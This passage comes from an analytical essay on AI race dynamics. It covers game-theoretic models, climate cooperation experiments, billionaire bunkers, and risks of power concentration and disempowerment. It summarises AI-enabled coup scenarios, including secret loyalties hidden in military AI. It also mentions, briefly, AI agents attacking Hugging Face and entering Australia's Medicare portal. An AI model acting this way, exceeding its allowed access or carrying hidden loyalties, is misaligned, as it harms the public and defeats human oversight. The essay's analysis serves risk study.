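| 37.5 to 62.5 | Deploy | Deploy first | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 62.5 | Deploy | Deploy first | The two sides together gain from AGI |

The suicide region sounds like a trap with no way out, but it is the range in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. The prisoner's dilemma starts above it, where AGI is valuable enough that a side would deploy even with no competitor. (The last row counts only the two sides. A third country that would share the catastrophe and none of the prize might well object.)

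The title of Abraham and colleagues' paper suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but their model also allows for an assurance game. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, each suffers the same loss, c. A cautious country's chance of beating one that accelerates is x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less.

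Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that the dividing line is a cost of 16:

| Shared cost (c) | Both cautious | One accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 66 for the fast country, 34 for the cautious one | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 46 for the fast country, 14 for the cautious one | 30 each |

A country facing a cautious rival gains by accelerating if the harm from a catastrophe, c, is 10, but loses if c is 30. If the rival is already accelerating, the country suffers c whether or not it accelerates too, so c cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model.

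Abraham and colleagues then let the countries keep investing, and earning from it, until AGI arrives. This can weaken cooperation even when the danger is great. With the cost of 30 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in each round, mutual caution is no longer stable if each country must stick to one policy throughout and a country that accelerates alone earns more than about 1.6 extra per round. Profits from ordinary AI products could therefore keep a race going between countries that would both stop if AGI were the only thing at stake. If countries can change policy, each can promise to be cautious until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the punishment can then last longer.

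The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is the better choice even against a rival that has stopped. People who think it is one often argue that if we don't build AGI, somebody else will, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as the standard answer to anyone who proposes to stop. This argument only addresses a rival that keeps going, and racing is the best reply to such a rival in both games.

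*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that both states would rather cooperate than defect, which makes it an assurance game, or what the paper calls a trust dilemma. It adds that the analysis holds even if the preference for cooperation is mild. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

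Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further, opposing the prisoner's dilemma view and arguing that racing is generally in nobody's interest. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and point out that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. On their account, r, which Tan's model takes as given, depends partly on policy.

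They also list dangers that fall on the country that races. For instance, if governments believe that AGI will bring world domination, they have a reason to attack a rival before it builds AGI. Only the leader bears the harm of such an attack, so that harm doesn't cancel out. If it lowered the payoff from deploying by 10 in the invented example, V would have to exceed 25 even against a rival certain to deploy, twice the original 12.5.

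Supporters of racing have two good replies. The first is that a delay may not improve safety much. Researchers may learn more from studying very capable systems than from spending extra years on weaker ones, and capable systems might do some of the safety research themselves. In that case, waiting would do little to raise π.

Losing to a dictatorship could also be far worse than getting nothing. Suppose the loser suffers a loss of 50 when its rival's AGI works as intended. If r is 0.5, a side should then deploy for any prize. But the prize V must still exceed 30 if r is 0.1, and 37.5, as before, if r is 0. Fear of domination is therefore a strong reason to race only for someone who already thinks the rival is fairly likely to go ahead.

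### Is China racing?

American arguments about r are mostly about China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and actions do not suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in being encouraged to move faster.

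Even the American government has not always acted as if it were in a race. It has loosened its export controls several times, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used it to argue that an American pause would give China the advantage. One company's plan isn't a national policy, but a government can support a company quietly, and a secret programme would be hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public.

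Their conclusion is plausible, but it has less independent support than one might expect from the number of papers. Dung also wrote *Against racing to AGI* with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and is an author of the paper by Roussel and colleagues.

China's current behavior is also only weak evidence about r, which depends on what China would do if the United States stopped. An American pause might reassure Beijing, or it might make the lead look easier to take. Rendall and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, in which American talk of a race persuades China to join one. The American assumption that r was high would then have raised it.

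The value of r is probably higher among American companies than between the two countries, because several competitors are close together and at least one is likely to continue. This would help explain why Anthropic has slowed down so little on its own. A national law can lower r for every company in the country at once, but it doesn't change r between countries.

### Inspections and shared benefits

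Inspections work mainly by lowering r, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will deploy. If they cut that estimate from 50% to 10% in the invented example, V would have to exceed 35 rather than 25. Abraham and colleagues add that a threat to punish cheating is useless unless someone can detect it.

But inspectors may also find that the rival is about to succeed. Tan expects inspections to calm the early part of a race, when neither side is close, and to set off a sprint near the end, because a side that thinks it is about to lose may deploy whatever it has. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams were less safe when they knew everyone's capabilities than when they knew nothing. The best inspections would therefore reveal whether a rival is keeping its promises but very little about how good its technology is. This is hard to arrange, since the number of chips in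 a data centre is evidence of both.

Sharing safety research could raise π. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and they argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. If shared research raised π from 0.8 to 0.9 for both sides, it would halve the chance of catastrophe from any given deployment. It would also shrink the saviour premium of a side that had thought its rival careless. But safer AGI is more attractive to deploy. If a rival is certain to go ahead, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 11.1, so both sides would be willing to deploy slightly sooner.

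Shared benefits enter the model as S, the share of the value that goes to the side that comes second. If S is a quarter, a side facing a rival that is certain to deploy will itself deploy only when V exceeds 25. If the rival is 50% likely to deploy (r = 0.5), V must exceed 40. Tan calculates that, with these numbers, an S of 40% would raise the threshold against a rival certain to deploy to the planner's 62.5. He suggests a windfall clause, in which the winner commits in advance to share its gains.

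Tan also considers making the leader post a deposit that it would lose if its AGI proved unsafe. To match the planner's choice, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, or 200 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post that much. But he also says the leader should forfeit the deposit for any launch without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows, and his formula does not include that rule. If the forfeit were certain, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example, because the leader would no longer discount the loss by the chance that things go well. However, no authority stands above the United States and China to collect the money.

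The windfall clause has a similar weakness. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else in every field, and it is hard to see who could then make it pay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate so completely. If spies and imitators could soon copy the winning system, the loser would get a share without any treaty, and both sides would have less reason to hurry.

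## Whether people cooperate against a shared loss, and what private escape changes

In the models of the AI race, both sides work out their own interest correctly. Since 2008, experimenters have tested what real people do when they can lose their money together. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard game, which imitates climate negotiations.

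Six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, they decide anonymously whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120 by the end, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, they may lose everything they have left, and they know the odds from the start. The €120 pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so no player gets a contribution back. A fair share is €20, or €2 a round.

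| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player's money if all pay €20 | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Players in the bottom row did better by keeping their money, so their result isn't a failure. The top row is more worrying because half the groups missed the target even though everyone was exposed to the loss and paying raised a player's expected earnings from €4 to €20.

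If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth also does better by giving €20. This makes it an assurance game, so a gain from selfishness does not explain this result. But a player who holds back early, hoping others will make up the difference, can leave the group too little time. A group that gives nothing for five rounds can reach €120 only if all six players give the maximum in every remaining round.

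### Rich and poor players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students, again in groups of six, and a 50% chance of loss. A computer made everybody's choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from each player, and in the other half it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the rest, which left three "poor" players with €28 and three "rich" ones with €40. The rich players were meant to represent countries that grew rich while using up the atmosphere's capacity for carbon. Players in some groups could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give.

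| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Equal sharing gave the poor players no reason to contribute. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a poor player would end up with €14, the same as the expected result if nobody paid anything more. A rich player would end up with €26 rather than an expected €20. The rich could fix this by paying about €3 a round while the poor paid €1, which is roughly how the successful groups split the contributions. Early generosity also mattered, with rich players giving an average of €3.17 in the first free round in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have contributed more.

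With only ten groups per version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as five successes against two about 17% of the time, even if inequality made no difference. The evidence for pledges is somewhat better: 13 of 20 groups succeeded with them and seven of 20 without. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* adds that communication did not sway real free-riders and helped mainly by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind.

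Another version, with 57 groups of six, separated the money players could contribute from the property they stood to lose. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 at risk, and poor players had €20 to spend and €30 at risk. The target was still €120, and missing it meant a 90% chance of losing the property. All the groups of rich players reached the target, none of the groups of poor players did, and about 60% of the mixed groups succeeded. Poor players would still have gained if they had all paid, since each would have kept €30 instead of an expected €23. But a poor group needed every euro its members could spend, so it would have missed the target if a single player had kept back €2.

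Some of these groups also faced an earlier deadline. If they had not collected €60 by the end of round five, they had a 20% chance in each later round of losing a tenth of what they owned. Three of nine poor groups then reached the final target, and rich players in mixed groups began to cover what the poor could not pay. The risk of a small loss soon evidently motivated people more than the risk of a large one at the end of the game.

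The poor do not always wait for the rich to contribute. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poor players contributed disproportionately in a similar game, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, whose players started with between €20 and €60, found the same pattern. Who pays seems to depend on how the inequality arose and what each side can afford. It can also depend on whether players may give each other money. The Frankfurt School, a German business school, describes on its blog an experiment with almost 1,000 participants in which allowing such transfers raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points and left even the rich participants better off.

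### When nobody knows how much is enough

In all these games, the players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the exact amount. Their 400 students each played once, in groups of ten, after making proposals and non-binding pledges. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

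| What was uncertain | Chips needed | Loss | Average chips bought | Catastrophe avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips needed | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the group needs 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and save €15. When the threshold is unknown and could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Including the small payment it brings, that chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the buyer, who pays €1 for it. Uncertainty about the threshold alone therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, which explains the collapse.

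When the students knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, the groups proposed higher targets, but most students bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no significant effect.

These results are relevant to AI because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, or how much testing would be enough. They suggest that rivals might cooperate without agreeing how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation depends heavily on whether they know where the danger begins. A diplomatic "red line" would not automatically fix this, because a company that goes slightly past a line chosen by negotiators may suffer nothing. The line would then need enforcement like any other rule.

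*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a test of whether warnings help people cooperate. It put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40. If a group missed its target, its members lost 90% of whatever they had left. A warning that narrowed the threshold to within 10% of its true value improved cooperation, though not reliably. Narrowing it to within 30% was not enough. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a warning of a kind, but it did not locate the point of no return nearly that precisely.

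### Buying a way out

The players in these games could protect themselves only by protecting everyone. *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) imagines a village that expects a flood, where the villagers can build one dam together or each build a wall around their own house. Suppose the flood would do $100,000 of damage to a house and a wall costs $30,000. The owner then has no reason to pay more than $30,000 towards the dam. Once she has built her wall, the dam is worth nothing to her, even if her neighbours will lose everything without it.

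Gross and De Dreu put 160 participants into groups of four to see how people choose between common and private solutions to a shared problem. Each participant received 100 points, worth €8, over ten rounds and lost whatever was left unless the problem was solved. The common solution cost the group 160 points, or 40 each. A private solution cost between 40 and 80 points, depending on the version, and saved only the person who bought it.

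When private safety cost 80 points, twice a fair share of the common solution, 80% of participants solved the problem together, but 15% still bought it. When it cost 40 points, 99% bought it, which was sensible because it cost the same as a fair share and did not depend on anyone else. Groups wasted points at prices between these two. On average, they chose the common solution only when private safety cost more than 1.7 times a fair share, and they could have saved 45 points by cooperating.

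Selfishness does not seem to explain who chose the private solution. In a separate test, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave more to the stranger also gave slightly more to the common solution, but they were no less likely to invest in a private one. People may have wanted independence or distrusted the others. The experiment cannot separate these motives, because the private solution was also certain to work for anyone who paid in full, while the common one could fail.

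In a second experiment, players could punish somebody else by giving up one point to take three from them. This made groups more likely to solve the problem together, but it did not reduce free-riding. The most generous contributors mostly punished players who were buying private safety, those players retaliated, and the punishment left the groups poorer overall.

Participants in that study could all afford the same protection. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) changed this in half of its 50 groups of four by giving two members 120 units per round and the other two 60. Everyone in the remaining groups had 90. The common solution cost 180 units.

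When people could not buy private safety, 78% of groups reached the common solution, and inequality made no significant difference. When private safety cost 45 units, none of the equal groups reached the common solution, but 93% of their members were safe through private purchases. They lost little, because a fair share of the common solution also cost 45 units. The unequal groups did worse. Although 26% of them reached the common solution, only 55% of their members bought private safety. The poorer members put a larger share of their money into the common solution and faced the highest risk of losing the rest.

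The richer members could benefit from the option of private safety without using it. At prices of 65 or 75 units, only they could afford it. When the poorer members contributed less, the richer ones withdrew their support, and the poorer ones then contributed more. Gross and colleagues suggest that the richer members were using private safety to put pressure on the others. The groups could also vote to let an outsider decide for them, which would have considerably narrowed the wealth gap. Poorer members voted for this 51% of the time and richer ones 37%.

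Groups may be willing to give up private solutions to a shared problem. Gross and Böhm (2020), in *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, let groups vote on abolishing them. Large majorities voted for abolition, and cooperation rose while inequality fell. But support for abolition declined as private solutions became cheaper.

Outside the laboratory, people often have to pay for common safety whether or not they use it. Matthew Warren, an editor at the British Psychological Society, points out that people who use private hospitals and schools still pay taxes for public ones. They can, however, withdraw their political support, and a government that loses enough of it may cut the budget for these services.

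### From students to states

A student who fails in one of these games goes home with less free money, while a government deciding about AI is dealing with a technology that could kill its citizens. Larger stakes might make leaders more careful, but being careful would also require them to give up more, and they would be spending other people's money and risking other people's lives.

The games also understate what someone can gain by not cooperating. A player who contributes nothing in the standard game saves the €20 that would have been a fair share, whereas a company that skips precautions might win most of an enormous market. For this reason, the games probably make cooperation against an AI catastrophe look too easy. But they also make it look too hard in another way, because the students were strangers who could communicate only through a few clicks, while governments can negotiate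 for years, inspect each other's sites and use trade to punish a country that cheats.

The exact success rates are unreliable. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Most of the players were also European students, and Scientific American's *How We Roll* raises the possibility that private solutions are more attractive in societies more unequal than the Netherlands. The difference Barrett and Dannenberg found, 18 successes in 20 against none in 20, is far too large to be luck, and their theory had predicted it. That is a good reason to expect uncertainty about the threshold to hurt cooperation among states as well, though we can't infer from it whether the United States and China would fail.

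A laboratory experiment cannot reproduce an unprecedented danger. The students knew that the catastrophe was possible and what would prevent it. Much of the dispute about AI is over those two points, and a person who doubts that there is any danger would not see themselves as facing the choice the students faced.

### Filters and fallout shelters

An ordinary quarantine isolates a sick person to protect the healthy. In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz describes an "inverted quarantine", in which healthy people treat their whole surroundings as contaminated and buy products such as bottled water, home filters and organic food to protect themselves. He argues that these products protect people less than they think, because nobody can filter everything they breathe, eat and touch. But buying them makes people feel safer, he argues, and so less inclined to demand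 that the government clean up the water or restrict harmful chemicals.

Szasz also looks at the American enthusiasm for fallout shelters in 1961, when President Kennedy encouraged families to prepare for nuclear war during the Berlin crisis. Few families built one, and interest soon faded as people came to doubt that a shelter would save them or that the world outside would be worth returning to. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which came in between, probably did much more to build support for arms control than the loss of faith in shelters.

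His argument about bottled water is plausible, though hard to prove. Someone may buy a filter because she cares about pollution, and campaign against pollution for the same reason. The sociologists Margaret Willis and Juliet Schor reported in 2012 that people who let social or environmental concerns guide their shopping were more politically active. They studied ethical shopping in general, which is not quite the same as self-protection, but their finding is a reason to doubt that every purchase replaces a vote or a protest.

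### Bunkers and remote refuges

Rich people can afford much more than a filter. In 2017, Evan Osnos reported in *The New Yorker* on a former missile silo in Kansas that a developer had converted into luxury flats, stocked with food and fuel for five years. A full floor cost about $3 million. LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman told Osnos he guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance", which could be as modest as a house in a remote place. Nobody has a reliable count, because owners have good reason to keep a refuge secret.

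A few individual cases are better documented. Peter Thiel, the investor, became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 and later bought land there, but the local council refused to let him build a lodge on it. *Wired* reported in 2023 that Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii would include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg has compared it to a basement. Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, apparently to protect themselves from people who wanted the technology.

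A well-stocked refuge would be useful in a long power failure and could keep its owner away from an infection until there was a vaccine. In a nuclear war, a farm in New Zealand would be a much better place to live than a city in the northern hemisphere. But the owner has to get there in time. In March 2020, New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners within hours of announcing it would do so, so a house there was no use to an owner who was abroad and had no right of residence.

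Living in a refuge may be harder than reaching it. Pumps, air filters and solar panels break, and few households include a surgeon. A large refuge needs guards and technicians, who have families of their own and may stop taking orders once money has lost its value. In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), the writer Douglas Rushkoff recalls a meeting with five wealthy men who asked him how to keep control of their guards after a collapse. A new government, or whoever had seized power, could also take the refuge.

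A bunker would not protect anyone from an AI system that was hostile to people and more capable than all of them, since the system could find it from building plans, satellite images and delivery records. If people instead lose control slowly, by handing over the economy and the government to AI systems, there may be no clear time to enter a bunker and no event to wait out once inside.

A refuge can affect its owner's decisions whether or not it works, because those decisions depend on what the owner believes. In the last section's hypothetical race, a catastrophe costs each side 100 and the rival is 50% likely to deploy anyway. A leader with no refuge deploys if the prize exceeds 25. A leader who believes a bunker would save half of what he stands to lose deploys if the prize exceeds 18.75. If the bunker is useless, he has exposed himself and everyone else to a larger risk than he intended.

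There is little evidence that the heads of AI companies expect private shelter to protect them if humans lose control of AI. Asked about bunkers in a 2023 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman said that he had reinforced structures but that none of this would help if AGI went wrong. Someone who believes that has as much to lose from extinction as a person with no shelter. Private shelter is more likely to weaken the incentive to prevent an engineered pandemic, because isolation could work. An executive who expects to wait out an epidemic on his own land has less personal reason to pay for safeguards that stop his company's models from helping someone start one.

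## Who gains and who pays: collective action or distributive conflict

Someone who expects a bunker to protect them has less reason to prevent a catastrophe. Other people oppose prevention because they would have to pay for it. For example, a company that delays a product loses sales, even if the delay makes everyone else safer. This is a distributive conflict, a dispute over who gains and who pays, rather than a collective action problem, in which all sides want the same result but fail to reach it. Political scientists disagree about which of the two explains the slow response to climate change, and the same disagreement applies to AI.

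### The argument over climate change

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) challenges the usual view that countries do too little about climate change because each would rather leave the work to others. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found that the evidence for this theory was weak given its influence. They argue that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries. For example, a carbon tax helps wind turbine makers and hurts coal mines, and a government's policy reflects which of them has more power.

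Aklin and Mildenberger argue that governments adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, with or without a treaty to deal with free-riding. For example, Finland taxed carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden in 1991, before there was a climate treaty. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed. If fear of free-riders held governments back, one might expect them to have done little without a treaty and to have relaxed their policies when others dropped out.

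They also argue that the two theories often predict the same behaviour. In 1997 the American Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The vote could reflect fear of free-riders, but a senator who wanted to protect coal mines would also have reason to object to China's exemption. Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, represented the coal state of West Virginia.

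Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of collective action do not predict that countries will do nothing without a treaty, or that they will match each other's behaviour. Suppose, for example, that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, and $20 of that falls on one country. The country gains from every cut that costs less than $20 a tonne, so it will make those cuts without a treaty and continue if a neighbour stops. But it will not make the cuts that cost between $20 and $200. Kennard and Schnakenberg conclude that evidence about unilateral action cannot be used to judge whether the collective action model is right.

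Their logic is sound, but it isn't evidence that free-riding is what holds governments back. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) made that complaint in the title of their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. A direct test would have to show what governments would do if they were sure others would do their share.

Some experiments on public opinion come closer to such a test. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) studied how people in ten major emitting countries respond to foreign pledges, and found that only unconditional pledges raised public support abroad. This fits poorly with the standard view, in which countries escape a prisoner's dilemma by promising to act if the other side does. But governments negotiate treaties, and they may care more about conditions than voters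 do.

The two explanations can also both be true. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, points out that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. A government under that pressure has more to lose by cooperating with other countries, so a domestic dispute can help cause international cooperation to fail.

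### Who would win and lose from slower AI

Slower AI development would also have winners and losers. In the table, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable systems.

| Group | What it gains from speed | What restraint would cost it | Its say over the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and senior staff of frontier developers | Profit, valuable shares, influence | Part of all three | Direct |
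| The American and Chinese governments | Growth and military power | Both, if the rival continues | Large |
| Workers whose jobs AI could do | Cheaper goods, perhaps at the price of their wages | Little, and it might save their jobs for a time | A vote, if they live in a democracy with a frontier developer |
| People with diseases that AI might help cure | Earlier treatment | Possibly their lives | The same |
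| People in countries with no frontier developer | Useful products, on the seller's terms | Later access to them | Almost none |

Suppose that a year's delay costs the owners of AI companies $100 billion and that the added safety is worth $300 billion to everybody else. The owners lose unless somebody compensates them. If everybody else paid them $150 billion, both sides would gain. But $300 billion spread over eight billion people is $37.50 each, and no one person's contribution would determine whether the delay happened, so each would leave the payment to others. The distributive conflict therefore contains a collective action problem among the people who would benefit from the delay. This case fits well with Olson's explanation of why small groups whose members have large stakes organise better than large groups whose members have small ones.

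One way to separate the two diagnoses is to imagine that the foreign rival has disappeared. If the American government would then slow its companies down, competition with China was the obstacle. If the companies and their investors would still defeat the law, the obstacle was at home. Real events point both ways. Anthropic asked for limits on everyone and accepted much weaker ones alone, as a company trapped by competition would. But the American government also let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, which is odd behaviour for a country that puts winning a race first, and perfectly ordinary behaviour for one that listens to a company with chips to sell. (Supporters of the sales said they would keep China dependent on American technology.)

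In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that states often have an incentive to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them, because these corporations make the state stronger against other states. The United States, for instance, preferred to exploit its near monopoly on internet traffic rather than regulate the internet with other countries. Reis thinks American and Chinese policies now favour AI innovation over governance for similar reasons. On this view, the rivalry between countries is real, and it also gives companies their best argument against regulation at home.

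Most countries have no frontier AI developer. Their citizens would die in an extinction like anyone else, but they own few shares in the companies developing frontier AI and have no vote in American elections. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects that a few companies in Silicon Valley and China could dominate the industry worldwide because they can deliver software anywhere. He thinks these companies could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which other industries would need to produce anything. Even Australia, a rich American ally, learned twelve weeks late that OpenAI's agent had entered its Medicare portal. A poor country would presumably have less influence.

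People in poor countries may not want AI development to slow down. A patient who lives a day's journey from a doctor may gain more from cheap AI medical advice than a patient in California, and may think a small risk of catastrophe is worth taking. Some people in these countries also work on AI, labelling data and moderating content, but they have little power over the companies that use their work.

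Research staff in the AI companies have much more, because their skills are scarce. Reis recalls that employees pressed Google in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI programme, though there seems to have been less resistance of this kind since. These employees are on both sides of the dispute, because they share the danger but many also hold stock that gains value when AI development speeds up.

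### When rulers no longer need the ruled

In Tan's model of the race, each side suffers a loss of D if its AGI goes wrong. If the catastrophe is that a small group takes permanent control of everyone else, D is zero for the group that succeeds, so making the outcome worse for other people does not deter it. Concentration of power is therefore the clearest case of an AI danger that not everyone shares.

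Rulers have always depended on workers to produce taxable wealth, officials to run the ministries, and soldiers and police to obey orders. Any of these groups can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. A force of obedient machines would not refuse such an order.

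*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) traces part of the growth of political rights to this dependence. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and widen political participation. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which the paper describes as one of the forces that later made both countries democracies. If AI replaces the workers and soldiers, a government loses that reason to care for its citizens, and surveillance makes it harder for them to protest.

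The loss of bargaining power could be large. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, so a strike by the whole workforce would threaten, very roughly, that share of output. If machines took over nine tenths of the work, a strike by everyone still employed would threaten about 6%. (The comparison is crude, because a few hundred people in power stations can stop an economy. They are also the people a nervous ruler would replace first.)

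Oil states are the closest real example. A government funded by oil needs few taxes, so it can ignore taxpayers and use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have shared much of the oil money while keeping political power to themselves. AI could likewise leave citizens comfortable but unable to remove their government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the new money arrives may matter a great deal.

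The same paper proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. Such a tax could pay for welfare, but it would also make the state fully resemble an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even an established democracy could fall. A head of state might commission AI systems loyal only to him, or a developer might hide a secret loyalty in systems it sells to the army. A few people could also keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup and hack other people's computers.

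Power could also concentrate between countries without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth keeps accelerating, even when both countries are on the same path. Suppose a country's output is inversely proportional to the time left before some future date, and the leader's date comes one year before the follower's. When the follower has ten years left, the leader produces 11% more. When the follower has two years left, the leader produces twice as much, and with 1.1 years left it produces eleven times as much. Real growth would hit physical limits before then, and the follower might steal or copy the leader's technology.

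Carvalho combines these dangers in what he calls a tail risk, a very bad outcome that he does not consider the most likely. In this scenario, policymakers eager for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, the companies absorb much of the rest of the economy, and their importance to security draws them into partnership with the state. Their owners no longer need workers or customers, so they have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income. At the extreme, they might see no reason for the masses to exist. He compares this to what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Unlike most economists who write about advanced AI, he thinks total output might fall.

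His argument depends on the elite being remarkably mean. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, 1% of it would equal all of today's output, so even slightly generous owners could keep everyone well fed. An elite that doesn't need other people isn't necessarily hostile to them, and most people support somebody who gives them nothing in return. But a population that lives on its rulers' generosity has no protection if the rulers change their minds or less generous people replace them.

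*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more broadly that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it would fail. The argument about workers and soldiers is a reasonable attempt to explain why correction would fail, but it holds only if AI replaces nearly everyone who could refuse an order. Unless progress was very fast, courts, voters and rival companies would also have years to respond.

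Uncertainty about who will win can restore some common interest. Suppose four groups each have a 25% chance of seizing power, which is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to each loser. Each group expects to lose 50, so all four would accept a rule that made a takeover impossible. A group that put its chance at 60% would expect to gain 20 and would refuse. An agreement against seizing power is therefore easiest to reach before any group has a clear lead.

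### When the winners lose too

Owners and rulers may also be wrong to think that AI will leave them in charge. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the power people lose must pass to other people. They describe a process in which human influence declines without a coup or a machine rebellion, because people keep handing decisions to systems that decide faster and more cheaply.

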